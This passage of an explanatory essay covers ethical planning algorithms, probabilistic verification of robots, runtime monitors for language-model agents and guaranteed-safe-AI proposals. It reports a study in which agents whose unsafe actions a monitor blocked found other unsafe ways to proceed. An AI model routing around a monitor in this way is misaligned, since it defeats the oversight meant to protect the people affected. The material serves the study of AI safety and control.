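Kolker and colleagues used a more detailed version of the case in their experiments. The delivery is 200 minutes away, and Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin, so waiting is practically certain to kill him. If he goes to Carla's house, there is a 0.2 chance that the police will catch him and he will have to wait. At the house he can leave money, and a larger sum is more likely to cover the cost of the insulin. Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying in every ten minutes without her supply.

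| Moral theories | Choice | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's wellbeing and Carla's, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's wellbeing first, then Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's wellbeing first, then Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Both, plus an equally ranked duty not to steal | Steal | 0.237 |
| Both, plus a duty not to steal without compensation | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

The choice depends on the ranking, as one would expect. If Carla comes first, no risk to her is acceptable, but if Hal comes first, any chance of saving him justifies endangering her.

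Kolker and colleagues suggest that the 0.109 in the first row arises because Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway. Their second question seems to rule this out. No other policy gave Hal better prospects, so his death after a theft is bad luck and cannot support an attack on his behalf. The attacks more plausibly come from the outcomes in which Carla dies.

The duty not to steal changed Hal's choice in the small model but not in this one, where it adds 0.128 to the non-acceptability of stealing. This equals the chance that Hal avoids arrest and survives the first two steps (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4), which suggests that the duty applies only to outcomes in which he lives long enough to steal. If so, a plan to steal becomes more acceptable under the duty as Hal becomes less likely to reach the theft. Most people who believe in a duty not to steal would also object to setting out to do it.

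The planner first searches for policies that no other policy beats on every consideration, then compares those policies by their arguments. The detailed model has 286 combinations of state and time, and in most tests the search examined 243 of them. The search left up to eight policies to compare. The whole process took about 44 to 59 milliseconds on a laptop with eight gigabytes of memory.

These times are short because the problem is tiny. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, and the program compares the histories of each policy with those of the others. Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory required to grow exponentially too, and recommend the algorithm for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. They may try using a random sample of histories instead, which would save time but could easily miss a rare disaster. Such a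 disaster is often the most important outcome to include in the arguments.

The planner can also take ordinary costs into account. Kolker and colleagues give the example of a system managing a company's investments, which might donate to charity until the company went bankrupt if it considered only ethics. They therefore set a budget for reaching the goal. The planner discards any policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget, then chooses the remaining policy with the lowest non-acceptability, using cost to break ties.

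### When people disagree about the theory

Stakeholders choose the theories and rank them. Kolker and colleagues describe stakeholders as the owners, regulators or affected people who must approve a system. If these people disagree, or one of them is unsure, a ranking is a crude way to represent their moral uncertainty. Someone who is 51% confident that utility matters more than the duty not to steal can rank the two equally or put utility first, which are the same options open to someone who is 99% confident.

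An alternative is to assign each theory a credence, a number for how confident someone is in it. The simplest method multiplies each theory's score for a policy by its credence and adds up the results. Suppose the credence is 0.7 in utility and 0.3 in the duty not to steal, and a theft scores −W under that duty. Stealing now scores 0.7 × −5 − 0.3 × W, or −3.5 − 0.3W, and waiting both hours scores 0.7 × −8.4, or −5.88. Hal should steal if W is below about 7.9 and wait if it is above. Neither theory supplies a usable value for W. A utilitarian has no use for a separate penalty for theft, and an absolutist would make it infinite, in which case even a 0.001 credence in the duty would rule out stealing.

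Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, propose a related sum. An action's expected utility adds up its value under each combination of a circumstance c and an ethical directive e, weighted by the probability of c and by the priority of e in that circumstance:

U(a) = Σ Σ P(c) × P(e | c) × u(a | c, e)

This allows a car to give pedestrians' safety a higher priority when pedestrians are likely to be nearby. Both weights in the formula are written as probabilities, but they mean different things. P(c) might be the chance of rain, which can be checked against the car's records, whereas P(e | c) is how much somebody thinks a directive should matter. The formula also requires u to measure every directive on the same scale, a difficulty it shares with the penalty for theft.

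According to Kolker and colleagues (2023), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman (2021) have the theories vote at each step on what a learning agent should do, rather than adding the scores together. Each theory has a credence and a limited voting budget, and learns through training to use its votes effectively. The limited budget should prevent a theory from winning merely because it uses larger numbers. The method still expresses each theory's preferences as utilities and handles chance by taking averages. Kolker and colleagues report that it struggles to compare utilitarian theories, which score each action, with theories of duty, which tend only to permit or forbid.

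Using arguments has an advantage here because the critical questions never require comparing one theory's scores with another's. But the program still adds up the attacks, and when it counts a certain theft as 1 and an 84% chance of death as 0.84, it compares the theories.

### Planning under one moral constraint

Other researchers keep morality separate from the machine's task. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, define an ethically compliant system as one that solves the problem

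maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

V(π) is how well the policy performs the task, and ρ(π) is a moral principle that is either true or false of the policy as a whole. Stakeholders decide what ρ contains. Svegliato and colleagues offer three simplified versions of moral theories:

- Divine command theory: the policy must have no chance at all of entering a forbidden state.
- Prima facie duties: the expected total penalty for neglecting duties must not exceed a tolerance.
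- Virtue ethics: in each state, the policy must choose an action that a moral exemplar has taken there.

This has the same form as Makarova and Abbas's method, which maximises utility subject to a constraint written in deontic logic. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for the moral behaviour of learning agents, describes a general version with any number of cost limits. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) lets a learning agent take any course of action that is sufficiently unlikely to violate a moral constraint. This rule sets a risk threshold like those discussed in the previous section.

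Svegliato and colleagues tested their system on a simulated car that had to cross a city. They calculated a "price of morality", which is how much worse the car performs its task when it has to obey the principle. Forbidding dangerous speeds made performance between 15% and 20% worse on three journeys. Also forbidding normal speeds near heavy pedestrian traffic raised this to between 21% and 28%. When the car copied a cautious exemplar who also avoided highways, a school and a college, it performed between 30% and 94% worse.

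Under prima facie duties, a larger tolerance reduced the extra travel time that ethical behaviour required, to between 7% and 19% at the largest tolerance. On one journey at this setting, the car neglected its duty of careful driving on the first road, where it drove at normal speed despite heavy pedestrian traffic, and behaved well on the roads that followed. Like the drone that took all the risk its threshold allowed, the car used its tolerance to save time. Its good behaviour on the later roads did not reduce the risk to pedestrians on the first.

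In a user study, seven planning and robotics experts tried to make a car obey a set of rules about speed and pedestrians. When they used prima facie duties, every policy was the fastest that satisfied the rules. When they adjusted the car's rewards instead, most of the policies were too slow or broke the rules. The first method took an average of 24 minutes and the second took 45. The sample is small, but the result supports keeping the moral requirement separate from the reward, because slight changes to the reward can have unexpected effects.

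A constraint has a serious drawback when every option is bad, because there may be no policy that satisfies it. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system "unrealizable" and advise its developers to reconsider its moral implications, or to change the model or the ethical requirements if that is safe. This is sound advice while the system is being designed, but it doesn't help a robot that is already in a burning hospital. They also suggest resolving conflicts between stakeholders by requiring the policy to satisfy everybody's principles at once, which makes it more likely that no policy will qualify. If one person forbids Hal to steal and another requires his chance of dying to be below 0.5, none of his three policies satisfies both.

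The retrospection procedure always returns an answer, because some policy must have the lowest non-acceptability. If that lowest value is above 0, the machine faces a dilemma, and engineers could program it to ask a human to decide whenever there is time.

### What a verifier can prove

All of these methods give a verifier something definite to check. In a finite model, a proof could establish that a machine always selects the policy with the lowest non-acceptability, or that a car's policy never enters a forbidden state. But the verifier needs to know exactly what the procedure is, and the 2025 paper defines non-acceptability in two ways. Its text and its diagram of Hal's case treat non-acceptability as the probability of justified regret under each theory, which gives 1.0 for stealing now. Its formula multiplies each outcome's probability by the number of attacks on it, which gives 3.0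 because all three possible histories of waiting attack every outcome of stealing on grounds of duty.

Hal waits under either definition. But under the second, a modeller could further raise the non-acceptability of stealing by dividing the outcomes of waiting more finely, for instance by recording whether Hal dies at home or in the street. Proving that a program implements the formula would then prove that its choices depend on this kind of detail.

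The ranking of theories is a moral judgement, so it cannot be proved correct, but a verifier can check how the machine's choice changes with the ranking. Two theories have three possible rankings, including the tie. Hal steals now if utility comes first, and waits both hours under the other two rankings. Knowing that the ranking determines whether he steals, stakeholders could discuss it before anyone installed the machine. Three theories have 13 rankings and five have 541, so the check remains practical for small models. A choice that is the same under every ranking would deserve more trust, although it would still depend on which theories were included.

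Descriptions of outcomes are harder to check. Hansson asks people to look back from every point up to the end of a development, but Kolker and colleagues' program does this only from the end. Kolker and colleagues ask whether a machine may ignore having made someone unhappy if it compensates them later. A description of the final state alone might not record that the person was ever unhappy. Svegliato and colleagues warn that a compliant system is only as good as its model, its ethical framework and the information the framework uses. A car whose framework covers pedestrians but not wildlife can comply and still run over a deer, so they recommend stating such limits in the owner's manual.

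A model can also leave out an option. In the small model, Hal can only wait or steal. He can't telephone Carla to ask for the insulin or call an ambulance. A verifier could prove that he makes the best available choice under every ranking of every theory on the list, but the proof would not show that the model omits these other options.

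## What is a guarantee worth when its probabilities are estimates?

The modellers chose 0.6 as Hal's chance of dying in each hour without insulin, but a hospital has to estimate its probabilities. Even if a model checker makes no mistakes, its verdict on the hospital's robot can be wrong for three reasons. The probabilities in the model may be inaccurate. For example, engineers may put the chance of a bump at 0.001 when it is 0.002. The robot may misread its situation, mistaking a patient for a curtain and driving on. Or the model may leave out a scenario, such as a fire door closing on the robot. Statistics can limit the damage from inaccurate probabilities and misreadings, but there are no records of a scenario that has never happened.

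### How a small error changes the verdict

Suppose the robot bumps somebody with probability p in each step of a journey, and must keep the probability of at least one bump below 10%. Over n independent steps, that probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, the probability over 100 steps is 9.5%, and the robot passes. If p is 0.002, it is 18.1%, and the robot fails. The threshold is at a p of about 0.00105, so a robot that should fail can pass if the estimate of p is only 5% too low.

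A model checker can print the result as 0.0952079, but most of those digits are meaningless if p is a rough estimate. To measure p to within 5% by counting bumps, the hospital would need to record about 1,500 of them, far more than it would tolerate.

### Checking every model in a range

Engineers who don't know a probability exactly can give a range for it. An interval model sets a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each transition, and represents every Markov chain whose probabilities lie within those bounds. The robot passes only if it would pass in all of these chains.

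A checker does not have to try the chains one by one. Let V(s) be the highest probability of an eventual bump from state s. Then

V(s) = max Σ p(s′) × V(s′)

where the maximum is over all probabilities p(s′) that respect the bounds and add up to one. To find it, the checker first gives every possible next state its lower bound. It then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state. At a junction in the hospital, the result might be:

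| Next state | Range | Chance of a bump from there | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | 0.001 to 0.003 | 1 | 0.003 |
| Blocked corridor | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Clear corridor | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.005 | 0.847 |

The worst-case chance of a bump is 0.003 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.847 × 0.005, or about 0.0102. If the engineers' best estimates are 0.002, 0.10 and 0.898 instead of 0.003, 0.15 and 0.847, the chance is about 0.0085. The robot would pass a limit of 0.01 on the best estimates but fail it in the worst case.

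This caution can lead the hospital to reject a robot that meets its standard. If the range for each step of the 100-step journey is 0.0005 to 0.002, for example, the robot fails the 10% limit even if the true figure is 0.001, which would satisfy it.

The risk estimate becomes more pessimistic when a model contains many probability ranges, because the checker usually sets all of them to their worst values at once. Suppose visitors crowd either the east wing or the west wing, but never both, and the robot has a 0.01 chance of a bump in a crowded wing and 0.001 in a quiet one. A trip through both wings carries a risk of about 0.011. An interval model that treats the wings separately allows both to be crowded, and gives a risk of about 0.020. Engineers can link the two probabilities in a more elaborate model, but such models are generally harder to check.

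Interval models, which give probabilities as ranges, separate chance from ignorance. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) applies this distinction to the automatic design of controllers for physical systems with uncertain parameters. However, the ranges don't account for anything the model leaves out, such as a corridor missing from a robot's map.

### What a clean record proves

The bounds usually come from testing. Suppose a robot completes n trips without a bump. If its true bump rate were p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can rule out a rate of p or higher, with 95% confidence, once that chance is no more than 0.05:

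(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 takes 299 clean trips, and 0.001 takes 2,995. "95% confidence" here means that a robot with a rate of p or worse would fail to complete that many clean trips at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean that the robot has a 95% chance of having a rate below p, which would also depend on how likely that was before the test.

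A hospital with five robots making 40 trips a day each could complete 2,995 trips in 15 days, but bumps are a fairly common kind of harm. To show that the robots kill fewer than one person in ten million trips, the hospital would need 30 million trips without a death, which would take the same fleet about 411 years. A single failure along the way would raise the number of trips required from about 3/p to about 4.7/p, where p is the failure rate to be ruled out.

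*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, and concludes that its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles. "Probably" is about right, but the confidence is only 63%, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of such a record. For 95% confidence, the car would need to drive three million miles without an intervention.

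They also warn that the result holds only under the conditions of the test. If human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them, the miles already driven are weak evidence about the new risk. A software update has a similar effect, because the clean record is for the old version. Repeating one trip a thousand times is much less informative than making a thousand different trips, because a software fault that the first trip doesn't trigger is unlikely to appear on the repeats.

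Building a model does not necessarily reduce the amount of testing. To show that a 100-step journey carries less than a 10% risk, engineers who test whole journeys would need 29 clean ones, or 2,900 steps. If they tested single steps and combined the results in a model, they would need 2,844 clean steps.

A model reduces the testing needed far more when a harm requires two failures. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of redundant components. If each fails at a rate of at most 1/n and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Suppose the robot hits a patient only if its camera misses them and its emergency brake fails. About 300 tests of each part without a failure would bound both rates at 0.01 and the joint rate at 0.0001, with at least 90% confidence. Establishing the same joint bound by testing the whole robot would take about 30,000 trials. But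 300 tests of each part are enough only if the failures are independent, and one loose power cable could disable both the camera and the brake.

Worst-case checking can also keep a robot from collecting the data it needs. Suppose the hospital has ample records showing a bump rate close to 0.02 on the short route, but has recorded only 50 trips by the long route, all without a bump. Those 50 trips rule out only rates above about 0.058. A robot that compares the worst cases will keep taking the short route, and nobody will find out that the long one is twenty times safer. The hospital has to send the robot by the long route deliberately, ideally first when the corridor is empty and then at busier times.

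### When the robot misreads the corridor

The bump rate depends partly on what the robot sees. Many robots recognise people with a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, and no one can write down a short rule for when it will fail. *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepDECS, a method for designing controllers that allow for these failures. Engineers test the network on labelled examples, then put its error rates into the Markov model as probabilities.

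The record of such a test is a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each answer for each true situation. The hospital robot's might look like this:

| True situation | Network reports "patient" | Network reports "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Patient in the way (200 photos) | 190 | 10 |
| Corridor clear (800 photos) | 24 | 776 |

The network misses 5% of patients and raises a false alarm in 3% of clear corridors. Suppose a patient is in the way on 2% of trips, and the robot bumps into them exactly when the network misses them. The chance of a bump is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 per trip. The robot also makes a needless stop on 0.98 × 0.03, or about 2.9%, of trips. Lowering the threshold for reporting a patient leads to fewer bumps but more needless stops, and a model checker can find a threshold that keeps both within their limits.

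*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) gives an algorithm for building the Markov chain. For each true state of the surroundings, the algorithm combines the probability of each possible reading with the move the controller would make in response. The chain then gives the probability that the complete system, including its perception errors, satisfies a temporal-logic formula.

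The error rates are estimates. Ten misses in 200 photos are compatible with a true miss rate from about 2.4% to 9%. At 9%, the chance of a bump is 0.0018 per trip and 16.5% over 100 trips, so a robot that meets the 10% limit at the measured miss rate could easily exceed it at the true one. Engineers can account for the small number of photos by putting the range for the miss rate into an interval model, but this does not account for differences between the photos and what the robot will meet on the ward.

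Errors also tend to repeat. If the robot takes three photos of the same patient and the model treats them as independent, the chance of missing the patient in all three is 0.05³, about one in 8,000. But if the network mistakes a pale gown for a curtain in the first photo, it will probably make the same mistake in the next two, and the true figure could be close to 0.05. The confusion matrix doesn't show this because it records the result for each photo separately.

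A system can deal with changing conditions by measuring its error rates again as it runs. In *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), a network predicts whether a collision will occur, and the model checker PRISM helps to choose the controller settings that maximise safety within a time limit. After the robot has run for a while, the system tests the network on recent data and puts the new confusion matrix into the model. In the case study, the new error rates changed the robot's expected completion time under the old settings from 11.86 to 11.28, and the system recomputed the settings. However, the method needs recent examples with reliable labels. If a robot drives past a patient without detecting them, it will not record a miss unless something else detects the patient.

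Conformal prediction takes a different approach, in which the network may give more than one answer. Engineers set aside n labelled photos that played no part in training. They score each photo by how badly the network's output fits the correct label, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the score in position

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 photos and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. When the robot takes a new photo, it keeps every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off. This set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α, here 95%. If the set is {patient, curtain}, the robot should stop, because the object could be a patient.

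This guarantee holds however bad the network is, because a bad network produces larger sets. If almost every set includes "patient", the guarantee still holds, but the robot hardly moves. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new photo and the test photos were equally likely to have come in any order. This assumption fails if the hospital changes its gowns or the robot starts working nights.

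Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all photos. Suppose 5% of photos show a patient in a pale gown. The sets could contain the correct label for only 19% of those photos and 99% of the rest, and the average would still be 95%. Patients in pale gowns would have good reason to complain, like the patient whose bed is beside the lift. The hospital could calibrate the method separately for them, but only if someone had noticed that gowns affect its accuracy.

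### Learning the probabilities by watching

Some robots and software agents now choose their actions with a large language model, a neural network trained on text that can turn an instruction such as "make dinner" into a series of steps. Engineers can't read off the probability of each step from such a program, but they can estimate it by watching the program and counting how often each step occurs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a monitor that does this and tries to intervene before the agent breaks a rule.

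Their example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method has four steps:

1. Experts choose the true-or-false conditions that matter: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether its time away has reached the limit. Each possible combination is one abstract state.
2. Engineers record the agent at work and convert each recording into a sequence of abstract states.
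3. They count the moves between states and use the counts to build a Markov chain.
4. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up its current state and computes the probability that it will stay safe from then on. If this falls below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes.

In the example, 31 of 184 recorded moves from "stove off, robot in kitchen" led to "stove on", a frequency of about 0.168. The monitor can adjust such frequencies so that a move nobody has seen does not get a probability of zero. If n(s, s′) is the number of recorded moves from s to s′, n(s) is the number of all moves from s, and k(s) is the number of next states that are possible in principle, the adjusted probability is

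P(s, s′) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k(s))

With 184 recorded moves and, say, three possible next states, an unseen move gets a probability of 1/187, or about 0.005. Moves that experts have ruled out, such as a crashed car arriving at its destination, stay at zero. Giving unseen moves some probability is a limited version of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, because it covers only moves between states that the experts have defined.

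Wang and colleagues also use a standard kind of bound to calculate how many recordings the chain needs. With that many, the chain's estimate of the probability of staying safe is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 recordings. Even then, if the estimate is 0.8, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9.

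Cars are harder because the monitor checks them many times a second, and they almost always remain in the same abstract state, with a probability above 0.999. Changes of state can have probabilities below 0.00001. A tiny error in such a number, repeated over thousands of steps, has a large effect on the final answer, as in the journey where 0.001 passed and 0.002 failed. With the adjusted probabilities, the bound would require an impractical number of recordings, so Wang and colleagues use the raw frequencies for cars, which require between 185 and 1,016. This weakens the guarantee, and anything that has not yet happened has zero probability in the model.

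In the experiments they used 30 recordings per scenario, well short of either requirement. They acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to see whether the monitor was useful with realistic amounts of data. The results are therefore evidence of how the monitor performed in these tests, but they don't carry the formal guarantee. Even with enough recordings, the guarantee would cover only sampling error. It assumes that the agent's future depends only on its present abstract state. If the states don't distinguish a pan of water from a pan of oil, the chain will give the same estimate for both, however many recordings are used.

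The driving tests used Apollo, a system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules, in a simulator. In seven scenarios where the car broke a traffic law or crashed, the monitor always gave a warning first. With θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives. The average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the seven scenarios, and was under a second in three of them. The monitor's calculation takes about 0.1 seconds, so a warning of 0.01 seconds is of no use.

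A stricter threshold gave longer warnings, up to 38.66 seconds at θ = 0.7, but the false-alarm rate on safe drives was 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7. Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the strictness of the threshold and partly to errors in the learned chain. The choice of scenarios probably contributed too, because they came from a tool for generating traffic violations, and chains learned from them may overstate the danger of an ordinary drive.

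The only threshold that produced no false alarms let the car continue until its estimated chance of a violation exceeded 70%, a risk nobody would accept. In these tests the estimates helped separate dangerous drives from safe ones, but a regulator could not have used them to set a risk limit.

The household tests used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, on a benchmark of domestic tasks. The monitor could stop the agent, or add a warning to its instructions and let it reconsider:

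| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agent still completed 80.4% of the tasks it completed without a monitor. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent finished only about one task in ten. Warning it at a threshold of 0.9 was clearly better than stopping it at 0.3, since with the warning it finished nearly as many tasks and was unsafe half as often.

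With a threshold of 0.9, 14.07% of runs with warnings were unsafe, so the threshold does not guarantee that the risk will stay below 10%. Unlike a shield, a warning does not block the agent's actions. The chain also describes how the agent behaved before it received any warnings. Once warnings change the agent's behaviour, the old counts may no longer apply, and the monitor does not update them while it runs.

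In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in such agents. They judge runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety, citing the 65.37% reduction as an example, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods. No system they reviewed gives a formal guarantee for a whole task.

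Their survey also suggests that a monitor may often be estimating the probability of breaking the wrong rule. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A monitor that works from a mistranslated rule could accurately estimate the chance of breaking a rule that nobody intended.

Dantas and colleagues review another study, in which a monitor blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that carry out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". This is a single study, and they give seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest rating for certainty, so the exact figures may well change. As with the hospital corridor that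 an engineer divided into 20 safe stretches, keeping each action within a limit doesn't keep the whole task within it.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

ProbGuard's chains have a handful of states, chosen by experts for one rule. "Guaranteed safe AI" is a much more ambitious proposal to give powerful AI systems quantitative guarantees about their effects on the world. Dalrymple and colleagues define such a system as having three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. The definition requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

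Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that world models vary in quality. A black-box simulator trained on data is at the weak end. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are better, and models proven to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics would be better still. Engineers already build adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers. For systems that deal with people, economies or ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues accept that building them by hand may be impossible, and hope that AI will help to write them.

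Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody will obtain strong guarantees of this kind in the near term. His main example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its software was free of certain internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

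Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested bounding the risk that a DNA sequence is harmful. Dickson replies that an exact prediction would require simulating a virus in a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a perfect simulator, engineers would need to measure the body's starting condition in detail. A reader commenting on the essay objects that nobody proposed the version Dickson attacks. Related proposals include machines that provably cannot produce *certain* pathogens, which requires a list of sequences rather than a simulated patient. The objection is fair, but the narrower guarantee does not cover a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list.

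Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, answers the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature itself. A safety proof needs a "sound overapproximation", a model that allows everything the world might do and perhaps more. Interval models are a simple case. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to treat people in a similar way, by checking the specification against a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do.

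This removes the need for a perfect simulation, but it makes the choice of the set crucial. Suppose the hospital robot's model allows a patient to step out at any moment, distance and speed. The model is then sound, but no moving robot can pass verification. If the model instead assumes that patients never step out less than a metre ahead, the robot may pass, but if a child runs out of a side room and breaks that assumption, the proof no longer applies. A comment posted under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that overapproximations can be both sound and informative in realistic settings. That seems too sweeping, since engineers achieve both for aircraft controllers, but supporters have yet to show that this is possible where people's behaviour is the main hazard.

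Dalrymple and colleagues make three replies to the charge that the world is too complex. The first is that a model can include uncertainty about itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 0.90 over 100 steps and 0.37 over 1,000. The formula is sound, but someone has to estimate ε. If engineers ran the system for 3,000 steps and the model was never wrong, they could be 95% confident that ε is below 0.001, as long as future conditions resemble the test. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that people should assume they won't, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

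They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. This reply doesn't show that a model accurate enough for verification is possible, because a verifier has to be right about every action it approves, using a model that people can inspect, while a dangerous system needs only one plan that works.

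Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, objects that the proposal hasn't solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. His objection is justified if the model is the doubtful part. But a proof can show what assumptions imply in combination, which a list of worries does not. For example, everybody involved already knew the assumptions behind the 25-square grid, and the PRISM analysis still revealed the 72% chance of a fall.

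Ammann recommends supplementing the model with a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a cautious backup controller when they diverge. Engineers can also verify a system for a short period at a time, and prove only that the backup could recover from any state the system might be in when that period ends. This would suit the hospital robot well, because it can stop within a metre. It would be less helpful for an action that can't be undone, like publishing a patient's records.

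A verifier would still be limited even if its world model were perfect. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed, finite verifier can certify every case of safe behaviour once the cases become complex enough, however much computing power it has. A verifier can still be safe if it refuses whatever it cannot certify, but it will then refuse some safe actions. The paper recommends verifying individual actions as they arise rather than trying to describe all acceptable behaviour in advance.

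The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful systems should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks their outputs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so there was less reason to pay for specialised ones. The programme would instead concentrate on mathematical tools that any AI system could use. Ammann, who has since become director, writes in the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved to those tools and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

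Neither document says that good world models proved impossible, and modelling physical systems with uncertain probabilities is still a goal of the new thesis. But its first priority is cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a program that controls which messages may enter a network. This is a sensible place to start because the verifier can work from the firewall's own code, so there is much less that the model could omit. The proof still depends on the hardware and on a correct statement of which messages to block. A hospital that wants a similar proof about its robot must also model the patients, whose behaviour is not specified in code.

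## Who decides how much risk is acceptable, and who bears it?

Governments are already writing rules for driverless cars, although pedestrians are as hard to model as hospital patients. A manufacturer cannot prove that its cars will never hit anyone, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The decision also affects who gets hurt, because a car can often make one person safer by endangering another.

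### Three tests of acceptable risk

British law requires developers to reduce a system's overall risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Roughly speaking, a manufacturer must add a safety measure unless its cost is out of proportion to the risk it would remove. A sensor that costs too much this year may therefore become compulsory when its price falls. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, point out that the result also depends on whether engineers compare the cost with each hazard separately or with all of them together. Suppose a £900 sensor reduces three hazards, and each reduction is worth £400. The sensor is too expensive for any one hazard, but the three reductions together are worth £1,200, so it is worth buying.

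ALARP doesn't compare a driverless car's risk with that of other vehicles. Many people would accept driverless cars if they caused less harm than human drivers do, because more people would die while we waited for safer ones. Menon and Alexander cite estimates by Kalra and Groves that releasing driverless cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human-driven cars would prevent 500,000 more road deaths over fifty years than a cautious policy would.

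The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, cites evidence that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, already passes this test. Waymo's own peer-reviewed research covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and reports 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. It also reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. These reductions are large, even allowing for Waymo's interest in the results.

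They provide little evidence about deaths, however. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving, or per 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. At that rate, human drivers would have had only about two fatal accidents over the same distance.

A stricter standard is that of a careful and competent driver, which British law applies to human drivers. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a car could beat the average and still fail this test. For example, a car that never speeds might cause fewer deaths overall but occasionally drive into an obstacle that any careful person would have seen.

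### Conduct or numbers?

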